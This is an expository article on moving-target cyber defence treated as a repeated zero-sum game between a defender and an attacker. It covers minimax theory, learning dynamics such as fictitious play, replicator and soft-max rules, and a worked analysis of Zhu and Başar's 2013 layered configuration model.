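# Moving-target defence as a repeated zero-sum game: learning dynamics, steady states and total risk

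## Moving-target defence and zero-sum games

Most computer systems change little once they are in service, so an attacker can scan one for weeks, find out what software it runs, rehearse on a copy and choose when to strike. In moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing the system so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The defender has to choose what to change to, and the attacker has to guess that choice. Game theory has studied this kind of contest since the 1920s. Zhu and Başar (2013), in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*, modelled moving-target defence as a series of games in which both sides learn from round to round.

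### What moves, and what it costs

Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou (2014) argue in *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* that the attacker's great advantage over a static system is time. Administrators leave a working configuration alone because changing it is laborious, and that stability later helps an intruder keep a back door hidden. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) point out in *Moving Target Techniques* that uniformity also helps attackers, because one popular program may run in identical form on millions of machines and a single working attack can compromise them all. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *moving target defense* by its effects on attackers: more uncertainty, a shorter window of opportunity and more effort needed for probing.

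A configuration is an arrangement that the defender can put in place, and its attack surface is the set of vulnerabilities it exposes. Other definitions are broader. NIST's *attack surface* entry includes every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. *Command and Control of Proactive Defense* adopts a measure by the computer scientists Manadhata and Wing, which weights each such point by how easy it is to penetrate and how much harm would follow. The narrower definition suits a game because it shows that changing configurations exchanges one set of vulnerabilities for another without repairing any.

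Okhravi and colleagues sort the techniques by the layer of the system that changes, and find a drawback in each.

| Layer | What changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The operating system and processor type beneath an application | Open files and connections have to follow the application; an attacker who can break one platform can wait for its turn |
| Runtime environment | The memory addresses that a program uses | A leak of memory contents reveals the new layout |
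| Software | The compiled code of a program, with its function unchanged | Needs the source code; running two variants and comparing them at least doubles the computing cost |
| Data | The encoding of data, such as user identifiers | Few encodings are in general use, and each needs extra code that may have bugs of its own |
| Network | The addresses of machines | Services that translate names into addresses can give the new address away |

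Randomising memory addresses is the moving-target defence that has succeeded in practice, and Linux, Windows, macOS, Android and iOS all do it. A defender can also move the defences themselves. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes a design in which the operator of a cloud network has a limited number of intrusion detectors and places them at random.

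Network addresses are the clearest example. On a typical small network, a computer has one of 254 possible addresses. If the address never changes, an attacker who tries them one by one needs 127.5 attempts on average and 254 at most. If the defender instead redraws the address at random after every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/254. Even this constant shuffling only doubles the average, to 254 attempts. There is no longer an upper limit, but an attacker who makes 254 attempts still has about a 63% chance of hitting the machine at least once. The larger benefit of shuffling is that an address the attacker has already found soon becomes useless. In *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense*, Carroll, Crouse and colleagues (2014) used probability models, simulation and real traffic records, and concluded that shuffling is an acceptable defence when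 a few vulnerable machines sit in a large address space.

Jafarian, Al-Shaer and Duan (2012), in *OpenFlow random host mutation*, designed a system of this kind for networks whose switches take their instructions from a central controller. Each machine keeps its real address but also has a short-lived virtual one, which changes at random at regular intervals. *FRVM* (2018), a later proposal for address shuffling, notes that an earlier technique disrupted active connections. A stable real address helps to avoid this sort of harm to legitimate users. However, Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian (2013), in *Random host mutation for moving target defense*, warn that changing addresses too often can cause delays and interruptions of service.

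The same trade-off appears in the other layers. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes it in terms of the interval between moves. A long interval gives the attacker time to scan the system and break in, while a short one wastes resources and degrades the service even when nobody is attacking. The paper also reports Farris and Cybenko's poll of security experts on 39 techniques. Weighing cost against effectiveness, the experts ranked randomised memory layouts and instruction sets highest and network randomisation lowest.

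A recent experiment had more favourable results for network methods. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) built a test network of five hosts and four switches that kept changing its traffic routes while an outside attacker tried to reach a database through a web server and an application server. When the routes changed at short intervals, the attacks succeeded only 4–20% of the time. Throughput rose by as much as 30.9%, although nine in ten of the earlier studies they reviewed acknowledge a trade-off between security and performance. However, the network was small, and the attacker knew that it had moving defences but not when they would move.

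Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that the advantage of moving disappears if the movement is deterministic, because an attacker with enough time will eventually predict it. The defender therefore has to randomise, and the difficulty is choosing the probabilities.

### Zero-sum games

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the simplest model of moving-target defence, the players are a defender and an attacker. The defender's actions are the configurations, and the attacker's actions are attacks, each of which works against only some configurations. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

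The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. A single number then describes each outcome, here the risk, which is the expected damage to the defender. The matrix $R$ has a row for each configuration and a column for each attack, and its entry $R_{ij}$ is the risk when the defender uses configuration $i$ and the attacker uses attack $j$. The defender wants the risk to be small and the attacker wants it to be large.

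Real attackers do not fit the zero-sum assumption exactly. A thief may earn far less from stolen records than their owner loses, and the money a defender spends on changing configurations does not go to the attacker. But the assumption is cautious, because a strategy that limits the damage from an attacker whose only aim is damage also limits the damage from attackers with other aims.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Let $f$ be the defender's, so that $f_i$ is the probability of configuration $i$, and let $g$ be the attacker's. The expected risk is then

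$$f'Rg = \sum_i \sum_j f_i R_{ij} g_j .$$

The smallest interesting example has two hiding places. A defender keeps a valuable file on server A or server B, and the attacker has time to search one of them. If the attacker picks the right server the damage is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the defender always uses A. An attacker who learns this searches A and does damage of 1 every time. Alternating between A and B is no better once the attacker notices the pattern. Choosing at random, with a 70% chance of A, reduces the expected damage to 0.7, which the attacker gets by always searching A. In general, if the defender uses A with probability $p$, the attacker can expect damage of $p$ from searching A or $1-p$ from searching B, and will choose the larger. The defender minimises this larger value by setting $p = 1/2$, which makes both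 equal to 1/2. Any other odds increase the expected damage from an attacker who knows them, up to 1 when the choice is fully predictable.

The attacker also has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the defender can put the file on the server the attacker won't search and lose nothing. An attacker who searches each server with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2, whatever the defender does. Since the defender can also keep the risk down to 1/2, neither side can do better against a competent opponent.

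### The minimax theorem

That the two guarantees meet is no accident of the example. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

$$\min_f \max_g f'Rg \;=\; \max_g \min_f f'Rg .$$

On the left, the defender chooses odds first and the attacker, knowing those odds, responds as harmfully as possible; on the right, the attacker commits first and the defender responds. By the theorem, both sides equal the value of the game, which is the lowest worst-case risk the defender can guarantee. The result surprised people at the time. According to *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Thoerem* (Roth, 2026), the mathematician Émile Borel had proved it for five-by-five matrices and thought it false for larger ones.

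The equality depends on randomising. If both players of the two-server game had to name a single server, the order would settle everything: the damage is 1 when the defender goes first and 0 when the attacker does. With mixed strategies, announcing the odds costs nothing, provided that they are the right odds and that the draw itself stays secret. (In a Stackelberg game one side does commit first, and once the payoffs are no longer zero-sum the order can matter again.)

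A pair of strategies $f^*$ and $g^*$ that achieves the value is a saddle-point equilibrium. Neither side gains by deviating from it alone:

$$f^{*\prime}Rg \;\le\; f^{*\prime}Rg^* \;\le\; f'Rg^* \quad \text{for every } f \text{ and } g .$$

In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Such a game may have several saddle points, but they all give the same risk.

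Even odds were right for the two servers only because the damages were equal. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) analyses an equivalent guessing game with unequal stakes. In terms of the servers, a successful search of A does damage of 1 and a successful search of B does damage of 2. A defender who tosses a fair coin now has an expected loss of 1, because the attacker will always search B. Leaving the file on A permanently would lose just as much. The best odds are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Searching A then yields 2/3 × 1 and searching B yields 1/3 × 2, so the expected loss is 2/3 either way, which is the value of the game. The attacker should also search A two times out of three, although the damage there is smaller, because the defender would keep the file on A if the attacker favoured B.

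Sometimes moving does not help. Suppose there are two configurations and two attacks, with risks of 2 and 1 in the first configuration and 3 and 0 in the second (Karlin and Peres use the same four numbers). A defender who stays in the first configuration never loses more than 2, and an attacker who sticks to the first attack never gets less than 2. The value of the game is therefore 2, and neither side needs to randomise. A defender who spent half the time in the second configuration would raise the risk from the first attack to 2.5. Okhravi and colleagues make a practical version of this point about platforms. If the attacker needs only one break-in, rotating through several operating systems can enlarge the attack surface, because a vulnerability in any one of them is enough.

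### From one round to many

In a one-shot game, the players choose once. In a repeated game, they play the same game repeatedly and can use what happened in earlier rounds. In a stochastic game, the situation changes from round to round, partly because of what the players do.

Moving-target defence is a repeated game. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes each reconfiguration as effectively resetting the attacker's information. That is fair for an address or a memory layout, but less true of how the defender tends to choose moves. An attacker who has watched a hundred moves knows something about the probabilities of the next one, even if the details of the last configuration are out of date.

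The defender also has to learn, because finding the saddle point requires knowing $R$, and few defenders can say in advance how much damage each attack would do to each configuration. The attacker often doesn't know $R$ either, so both try actions, observe the results and adjust. It is far from obvious that this leads them to the equilibrium, because when the other side plays its equilibrium probabilities, every action in a player's own equilibrium mixture has the same expected payoff, and the payoffs give that player no incentive to move towards the right mixture. Pawlick and colleagues, who include Zhu, write that the steady states of learning in Zhu and Başar's 2013 model correspond to equilibria of the games. However, a steady state is a point where learning would stop, and the players may never reach it.

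If neither side knows the payoffs and both learn by playing, it is unclear whether they will reach the equilibrium of each round, or stage game, and whether the defender should aim for it. That equilibrium, a saddle point, minimises the worst-case risk of a single round only. A configuration that is slightly more dangerous today may be the better choice if it removes an intruder who would otherwise stay for months, and one that is slightly safer may not be worth the disruption of switching to it.

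## How players learn in repeated games: results up to 2012

By 2012, game theorists had several rules for how players adjust their play in a repeated game. Some require a player to know the whole risk matrix $R$ and the opponent's past moves, while others require only the damage done in each round. The rules can also produce different long-run play, even in the two-server game.

### Fictitious play

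The oldest rule assumes that the opponent draws every move from the same fixed probabilities. Each player estimates those probabilities from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves and chooses the action that does best against them. George Brown of the RAND Corporation published this rule in 1951 under the name *fictitious play*. It grew out of his 1949 memorandum, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, which presented several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a game. Brown had the players update in turn, whereas nearly all later authors have them update simultaneously (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*).

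In the two-server game with equal damages, suppose both players update simultaneously, start with A and choose A whenever the servers look equally good. The defender uses A once, B for the next five rounds, A for nine, B for thirteen and A for seventeen. The share of rounds on A is 17% after round 6, 67% after round 15, 36% after round 28 and 60% after round 45. The swings narrow around one half, the saddle-point probability, but the runs on a single server keep getting longer.

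Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to the value of every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If each player's past action frequencies are read as a mixed strategy, the worst-case risk of the defender's strategy and the risk guaranteed by the attacker's strategy both approach the value of the game. The gap is the difference between these two risks.

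Her proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. It divides the history into long blocks of equal length. If every action of both players is a best response at some moment in a block, the running totals for the different actions stay close together, and the accumulated gap (the gap multiplied by the number of rounds so far) is at most a fixed multiple of the block length. In any other block, at least one action is never a best response, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, and the accumulated gap hardly grows. Dividing the accumulated gap by the number of rounds then shows that the gap tends to zero.

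The theorem concerns averages, so the moves themselves can keep switching. Berger notes that if the moves do settle, they must settle at an equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side sticks to one action. In a game that requires randomising, they therefore never settle. This is a serious weakness for a defender, because the record of past play determines every move except in ties, and an attacker who knew the rule could predict each move. In the two-server game, the defender would then alternate between A and B, using each with the ideal frequency of one half, but suffer damage of 1 in every round.

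Convergence can also be very slow. Robinson's argument implies that with $m$ configurations and $n$ attacks, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten of each, this bound allows for a game in which halving the gap takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, at which four times as many rounds would halve the gap. Rock-paper-scissors does converge at that rate, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gave a computer-checked proof that for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards there is a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$, so no single rate of this form holds for all zero-sum games.

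If a player has many equilibrium strategies, the averages may approach the set of these strategies without converging to any one of them. Suppose the defender of the two servers gets a third option, which limits the damage to 1/4 whichever server the attacker searches. The defender's best strategy is to use this option every time, and any probability of searching A between 1/4 and 3/4 is then an equilibrium strategy for the attacker. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in games of this kind, if the player with many equilibrium strategies starts with no prior record, that player's average never converges to a single point, however the players break ties.

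If the game is not zero-sum, the frequencies may never converge, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a three-by-three example. Fictitious play would also be hard for a network defender to use, because the defender would have to know all of $R$ and notice every attack, including the failed ones.

### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where they describe how a type spreads through a population if it reproduces faster than average. With probabilities in place of population shares, the same equations describe learning:

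$$\dot f_i = f_i\,\big[f'Rg-(Rg)_i\big],\qquad \dot g_j = g_j\,\big[(f'R)_j-f'Rg\big].$$

The dot denotes a rate of change. $(Rg)_i$ is the risk of configuration $i$ against the attacker's current attack probabilities, and $f'Rg$ is the average risk over the defender's mixture. Configurations safer than this average gain probability, and more dangerous ones lose it. In the attacker's mixture, attacks that do more damage than average gain probability.

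The probability of each action changes in proportion to its current value, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every pair of pure strategies is therefore a steady state, including pairs far from any equilibrium.

In the two-server game, let $p$ be the probability that the defender uses A and $q$ the probability that the attacker searches it. The equations reduce to

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2q),\qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

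If the defender favours A, the attacker's odds shift towards A. This makes B safer, so the defender's odds shift towards B, the attacker's follow, and the cycle repeats. The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ has zero time derivative under the equations, so it stays at its starting value. It reaches its maximum of 1/16 only at the saddle point, $p=q=1/2$, and each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. If the defender starts with a 70% chance of A and the attacker starts with even odds, the defender's chance of A will swing between 70% and 30% indefinitely.

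The same happens in any two-by-two zero-sum game whose only saddle point $(p^*,q^*)$ gives every action some probability. The constant quantity is then $p^{p^*}(1-p)^{1-p^*}q^{q^*}(1-q)^{1-q^*}$.

The average strategies again match the equilibrium. In the two-server game, dividing the first equation by $p(1-p)$ gives the rate of change of $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ on the left and $1-2q$ on the right. Over a full loop $p$ returns to its starting value, so the left side integrates to zero and $q$ must average 1/2. The second equation gives the same result for $p$.

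### Soft-max choice

Soft-max choice, or Boltzmann choice, turns a list of estimated risks into odds. If $\hat r_i$ is the defender's estimate of the risk of configuration $i$, its probability is

$$\beta_i=\frac{e^{-\hat r_i/\epsilon}}{\sum_k e^{-\hat r_k/\epsilon}} .$$

The attacker uses the same formula without the minus signs. The number $\epsilon$, called the temperature by analogy with physics, controls how strongly the odds respond to differences in risk. If the estimated risks are 0.4 and 0.6, the defender chooses the safer configuration with a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.1 and more than 99.99% at 0.02. The choice is almost uniform at high temperatures and almost a best response at temperatures near zero.

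If both players move their probabilities gradually towards their soft-max responses, the defender's equation is $\dot f=\beta(g)-f$, and the attacker's has the same form. With two actions each, the closed loops of replicator dynamics cannot occur, because the term $-f$ and its counterpart for the attacker shrink the area of any region of starting points at a constant rate, while the area inside a closed loop would have to stay the same.

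At any positive temperature, the players give some probability to inferior actions, so the steady state is only close to a saddle point. In the unequal version of the game, with damages of 1 on A and 2 on B, both players choose A with probability 2/3 (about 66.7%) at the saddle point. At a temperature of 0.1, the steady-state probability of A is about 68.6% for the defender and 64.1% for the attacker. Lowering the temperature brings the steady state closer to the saddle point.

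### From noisy rounds to a differential equation

These differential equations use exact expected payoffs, but a real player sees one noisy result at a time. Stochastic approximation is the branch of probability theory that connects the two. The simplest case is a defender who estimates the risk of one configuration while the attacker's odds stay fixed. After observing damage $r_t$, the defender moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

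$$\hat r_{t+1}=\hat r_t+\mu_t\,(r_t-\hat r_t).$$

The step size $\mu_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Write the damage as $r_t=\bar r+\xi_t$, where $\bar r$ is the true risk and $\xi_t$ is noise that averages zero. The change in the estimate then splits into two parts:

$$\hat r_{t+1}-\hat r_t=\mu_t\,(\bar r-\hat r_t)+\mu_t\,\xi_t .$$

Now imagine a clock that advances by $\mu_t$ in round $t$. When the steps are small, the first part is a short move along the solution of

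$$\frac{d\hat r}{d\tau}=\bar r-\hat r ,$$

where $\tau$ is the time on that clock. This equation brings the estimate to $\bar r$ exponentially fast. For the noisy process to follow it all the way, the steps have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_t \mu_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t \mu_t^2<\infty .$$

The first condition keeps the clock running. If the steps were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum would be finite and half of the initial error would remain for ever. The second makes the noise die out. If the noise is independent from round to round with variance $\sigma^2$, everything it contributes after round $T$ has a variance of at most $\sigma^2\sum_{t\ge T}\mu_t^2$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. A constant step of 0.1 breaks this condition, and the estimate keeps jittering with a standard deviation of about 23% of that of a single observation. (A constant step does have the advantage of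 responding to an opponent who changes late in the game.)

The steps $\mu_t=1/(t+1)$ satisfy both conditions and make the estimate a plain average of the observations. Fictitious play updates beliefs by the same rule. However, time measured by the sum of these steps advances slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million.

The method also works for strategies. Suppose an attacker who has just used attack $j$ and done damage $r_t$ moves its mixed strategy $g$ a fraction $\lambda_t r_t$ of the way towards always using $j$. Averaged over both players' random choices, the change in $g_j$ is $\lambda_t g_j\big[(f'R)_j-f'Rg\big]$, which is a small step of the replicator equation. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix $R$ or the defender's moves.

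Stochastic approximation shows that the learning follows the equation, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. If the equation's solutions cycle, the players' strategies don't settle. The method also doesn't give the speed of convergence in ordinary rounds. Wang points out that the continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at rate $1/t$, much faster than the round-by-round version.

### Players with different rules

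In all the examples so far, both sides use the same kind of rule, which is an odd assumption for an attacker and a defender with different information. Zhu and Başar studied this problem with Hamidou Tembine in three works that they later cited in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*. The first, *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2011), covers games in which neither player knows the payoffs or sees the other's actions. Each player estimates the payoffs of its own actions from experience, and the two may use different rules, which is what *heterogeneous learning* means.

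Their main theorem covers a soft-max learner playing against one whose rule follows replicator dynamics. If one learns much more slowly than the other, and both start with some probability on every action, play converges with probability one to an approximate saddle point. The difference in speed helps because the fast player adapts to the slow player's current action probabilities before they change much.

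In tests on a small intrusion game with a value of 2.6 and random noise on every payoff, the players' choice probabilities took about 6,000 rounds to settle when both sides used soft-max with a temperature of 1/20. They also settled with a soft-max attacker and a replicator-type defender, but that time is reported as 80 seconds, so the speeds are hard to compare. Research on players with different learning rules stayed limited for years, and *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) still described existing results as mainly about players with the same rule.

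In *hybrid learning*, a player also switches between learning rules over time. In *Distributed Strategic Learning with Application to Network Security*, Zhu, Tembine and Başar showed that if a player picks a rule at random each round with fixed weights, the resulting differential equation is the weighted average of the equations for the separate rules. They tested this on a non-zero-sum game between a network administrator and an intruder, in which the administrator's equilibrium probability of strong protection was 0.5.

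| Rules in use | Administrator's probability of strong protection |
|---|---|
| Replicator-type, both players | Did not converge; its average over time approached 0.5 |
| Soft-max, both players, temperature 1/50 | Settled at 0.528 |
| Equal mixture of the two rules, both players | Settled at 0.515 |

In this one simulation of a two-by-two game, the mixture was as stable as soft-max and had roughly half the error. The general results are narrow. The abstract of the third work, Zhu, Tembine and Basar (2013), *Hybrid learning in stochastic games and its applications in network security*, lists convergence results for games with two actions and for potential games, in which a single function reflects every player's gain from changing action. A contest between an attacker and a defender is rarely a potential game, because their interests conflict.

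Later summaries differ on the merits of the two rules. *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) calls the replicator-type rule "robust yet inefficient" and soft-max "fragile yet efficient". The slides for a talk, *Entanglement of Learning and Security* (Zhu, 2019), appear to swap these labels. The slides fit the original experiments better, because soft-max settled slowly in them, while the replicator-type rule could circle indefinitely or get stuck where an action has probability zero. However, there is little evidence that the replicator-type rule is efficient.

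In these titles, "stochastic" means that the payoffs vary with a random state, but the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. An intruder who gains a foothold, however, changes the situation for later rounds. The authors left games of that kind to future work, calling convergence in them "a very challenging open problem".

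## The 2013 model of configurations, vulnerabilities and attack paths

Zhu and Başar presented *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* in November 2013 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. Their model divides a system into layers that an attacker crosses on the way to a target. But they solve a separate game at each layer, and breaking through one layer does not affect the game at the next.

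### Layers and attack surfaces

The motivating case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme. As Zhu and Başar describe it, the worm entered on an infected USB drive and spread from an employee's workstation through intermediate networks to the industrial control system. On the way it exploited flaws in print servers, a database and the project files of Siemens controllers. It needed a working exploit at every step, so changing any one of these components might have stopped it.

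The model numbers the layers $l = 1, \dots, N$. Layer $l$ has a finite set of vulnerabilities, $V_l$, and a finite set of configurations, $C_l$. The *vulnerability map* connects the two:

$$\pi_l : C_l \to 2^{V_l}.$$

Here $2^{V_l}$ is the set of all subsets of $V_l$. The map gives each configuration $c$ its attack surface $\pi_l(c)$, the set of vulnerabilities that it exposes. This definition is Zhu and Başar's own. They credit Manadhata and Wing's measure as their inspiration, but they keep only the list of vulnerabilities and record the harm separately. A year later, Zhuang and colleagues wrote that "attack surface" still had no standard meaning.

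Public records are enough to build such a map for real software. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (2017), Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues built one for a web application that could run in Python or PHP, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for entries from January 2013 to August 2016 and found 287 distinct vulnerabilities that at least one of their three types of attacker could use. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) still assigns a set of vulnerabilities to each configuration.

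### The stage game

Each vulnerability $v_{l,j}$ has exactly one attack, $a_{l,j}$, that exploits it. The defender picks a configuration $c_{l,i}$, the attacker picks an attack, and the damage is

$$r_l(a_{l,j},c_{l,i})=\begin{cases}D_{ij} & \text{if } v_{l,j}\in\pi_l(c_{l,i}),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $D_{ij}$ is an amount of money. It can depend on the configuration as well as the attack, because the same flaw may give access to more data in one arrangement than in another. (The formula in the 2013 paper has a wrong index on the configuration, and so does the restatement by Huang and Zhu. A later version in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) has the right one.)

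For each layer $l$, these damages form a risk matrix $R_l$ with a row for each configuration and a column for each attack. If the players use mixed strategies $f_l$ and $g_l$, the risk at layer $l$ is $\bar r_l(f_l,g_l)=f_l'R_l\,g_l$, as in any zero-sum game. Each layer has its own saddle point and value.

Zhu and Başar's 2013 paper models a series of zero-sum games, as the survey by Pawlick and colleagues says. The survey also says that the paper uses Markov decision processes, but the paper contains none. A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, a state, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. Zhu and Başar's model has two players who face the same table of damages in every round. The players' probabilities change as they learn, and the new ones depend on the old, but neither player plans ahead. States and transition probabilities appear in the paper only in a proposal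 for future work.

### Attack paths, and why the layers are separate

The paper's main example has four layers with three vulnerabilities each. At the first layer, configuration $c_{1,1}$ exposes $v_{1,1}$ and $v_{1,2}$, while $c_{1,2}$ exposes $v_{1,2}$ and $v_{1,3}$. The three deeper layers each stay in one configuration that exposes two vulnerabilities. With $c_{1,1}$ in place, an attacker can follow the path

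$$v_{1,1}\to v_{2,2}\to v_{3,2}\to v_{4,2}$$

to the physical equipment behind the last layer. If the defender switches the first layer to $c_{1,2}$, then $v_{1,1}$ is no longer exposed and the attack fails at its first step.

The switch closes only some of the attack paths. If a successful exploit gives access to everything exposed at the next layer, there are $2^4 = 16$ open paths before the switch. Changing the first layer closes the eight that start at $v_{1,1}$ and opens eight that start at $v_{1,3}$. The eight that start at $v_{1,2}$ stay open, so an attacker who has prepared one of them can still use it.

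Zhu and Başar solve each layer separately on the ground that this is reasonable if attackers can probe and exploit all the layers at the same time. The total risk across the layers is then a sum,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{N}\bar r_l(f_l,g_l),$$

in which each term depends on the strategies at one layer only. Minimising the worst case of the sum is the same as minimising the worst case of every term. It is also much less work. With two configurations and three attacks at each of four layers, the defender solves four games of two rows and three columns. A single game for the whole system would have 16 rows and 81 columns.

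But the attacker in their example, like Stuxnet, crosses the layers in order. Damage at an inner layer then depends on whether the attack succeeded at the outer ones, so the sum can no longer be separated by layer. Zhu and Başar acknowledge this and suggest a stochastic game for such attacks. Huang and Zhu still treated the layers separately in 2019. In the 2021 version, the attacker acts at a layer only after reaching it, but the defender still solves one layer at a time.

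Software compatibility can also make the layers depend on each other. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues define a configuration as a combination of technologies across all the layers, because a component at one layer may not work with every component at another. A defender who drew each layer's configuration independently could end up with a system that doesn't run.

### Two configurations, three vulnerabilities

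The first layer of the paper's example is small enough to solve by hand. Drop the layer index, and let the damages be 3 for $v_1$, 1 for $v_2$ and 2 for $v_3$, whichever configuration exposes them:

| | Attack on $v_1$ | Attack on $v_2$ | Attack on $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A defender who always uses $c_1$ can lose 3, and one who always uses $c_2$ can lose 2. The best fixed configuration is therefore $c_2$, with a risk of 2.

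Now let the defender use $c_1$ with probability $p$. The attacker expects $3p$ from attacking $v_1$, exactly 1 from $v_2$, and $2(1-p)$ from $v_3$. Raising $p$ makes the attack on $v_1$ more profitable and the attack on $v_3$ less so, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$3p = 2(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.4 .$$

Both attacks then yield 1.2. The attack on $v_2$ yields only 1, so it doesn't affect the result.

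The same value follows from the attacker's side. An attacker who targets $v_1$ with probability $q$ and $v_3$ otherwise expects $3q$ against $c_1$ and $2(1-q)$ against $c_2$. These are equal at $q = 0.4$, where the attacker expects 1.2 whatever the defender does. At the saddle point, therefore, the defender uses $c_1$ with probability 0.4 and $c_2$ with probability 0.6, while the attacker targets $v_1$ with probability 0.4 and $v_3$ with probability 0.6. The value of the game is 1.2, 40% below the risk of the best fixed configuration.

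At this saddle point, 48% of attacks fail. The attacker hits an exposed $v_1$ with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and an exposed $v_3$ with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. An attack on $v_2$ would always succeed, but the attacker has a higher expected payoff from attacking $v_1$ and $v_3$, which are worth more when they succeed.

Zhu and Başar also propose a separate measure of how vulnerable a layer is. They spread each configuration's probability evenly over the vulnerabilities it exposes, which gives a distribution $\eta$ over vulnerabilities, and compute its relative entropy from the attacker's distribution:

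$$\psi=\sum_j \eta_j\ln\frac{\eta_j}{g_j}.$$

They read a larger $\psi$ as a safer system, because the attacker's effort then matches the exposed vulnerabilities less well. In their example, the attacker picks each of the three attacks with probability 1/3 and the defender uses the two configurations equally often, so $\eta = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$ and $\psi \approx 0.06$. If the defender always used $c_1$, $\eta$ would be $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and $\psi$ would rise to about 0.41, even though two attacks in three succeed either way. Expected damage is a better guide to safety, since $\psi$ also ignores the size of the damage. At the saddle point above, $\psi$ is infinite because the attacker never targets $v_2$, but the defender still expects to lose 1.2 per round.

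### The floor set by shared vulnerabilities

Both configurations expose $v_2$. If its damage rises from 1 to 1.5, an attacker who always targets it gets 1.5 in every round, whatever $p$ the defender chooses. The other two attacks yield at most 1.5 on average when $3p \le 1.5$ and $2(1-p) \le 1.5$, so any $p$ from 0.25 to 0.5 is optimal and the value of the game is 1.5.

The same reasoning applies to any vulnerability $j$ that every configuration exposes. An attacker who always exploits it expects

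$$\sum_i f_i D_{ij}\;\ge\;\min_i D_{ij},$$

so the value of the game can't be lower than the smallest damage the vulnerability does in any configuration. Movement cannot lower this floor. In the example, the value is 1.2 or the damage of $v_2$, whichever is larger:

| Damage of $v_2$ | Risk of the best fixed configuration | Value of the game | Optimal probability of $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
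| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Any |

Once the shared vulnerability does damage of 2 or more, the defender may as well stay in $c_2$.

Zhu and Başar's own numerical example is in this range. It has the same two attack surfaces, with damages of 1, 2 and 3 for the three vulnerabilities. The shared vulnerability sets a floor of 2, and a defender who stays in $c_{1,1}$ already achieves it, so the game they chose to demonstrate moving-target defence is one in which moving gains nothing. They also misstate the equilibrium, giving it as $c_{1,2}$ against the attack on $v_{1,2}$. An attacker who faced $c_{1,2}$ every time would switch to $v_{1,3}$ and get 3. In fact the defender has to use $c_{1,1}$ at least a third of the time. (The paper calls the attacker the minimiser and the defender the maximiser in this example, which reverses its own definitions. The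 stated equilibrium is wrong under either reading.)

Adding configurations doesn't remove the floor. Suppose there are $m$ configurations, and configuration $i$ exposes a single vulnerability of its own with damage $D_i$. The defender equalises the attacks by choosing each configuration with probability proportional to $1/D_i$, and the value is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/D_i}.$$

With ten configurations and damages of 1, the risk falls from 1 to 0.1. If all ten also share a vulnerability with damage 0.5, the risk is 0.5, and using only two of the configurations would give the same risk.

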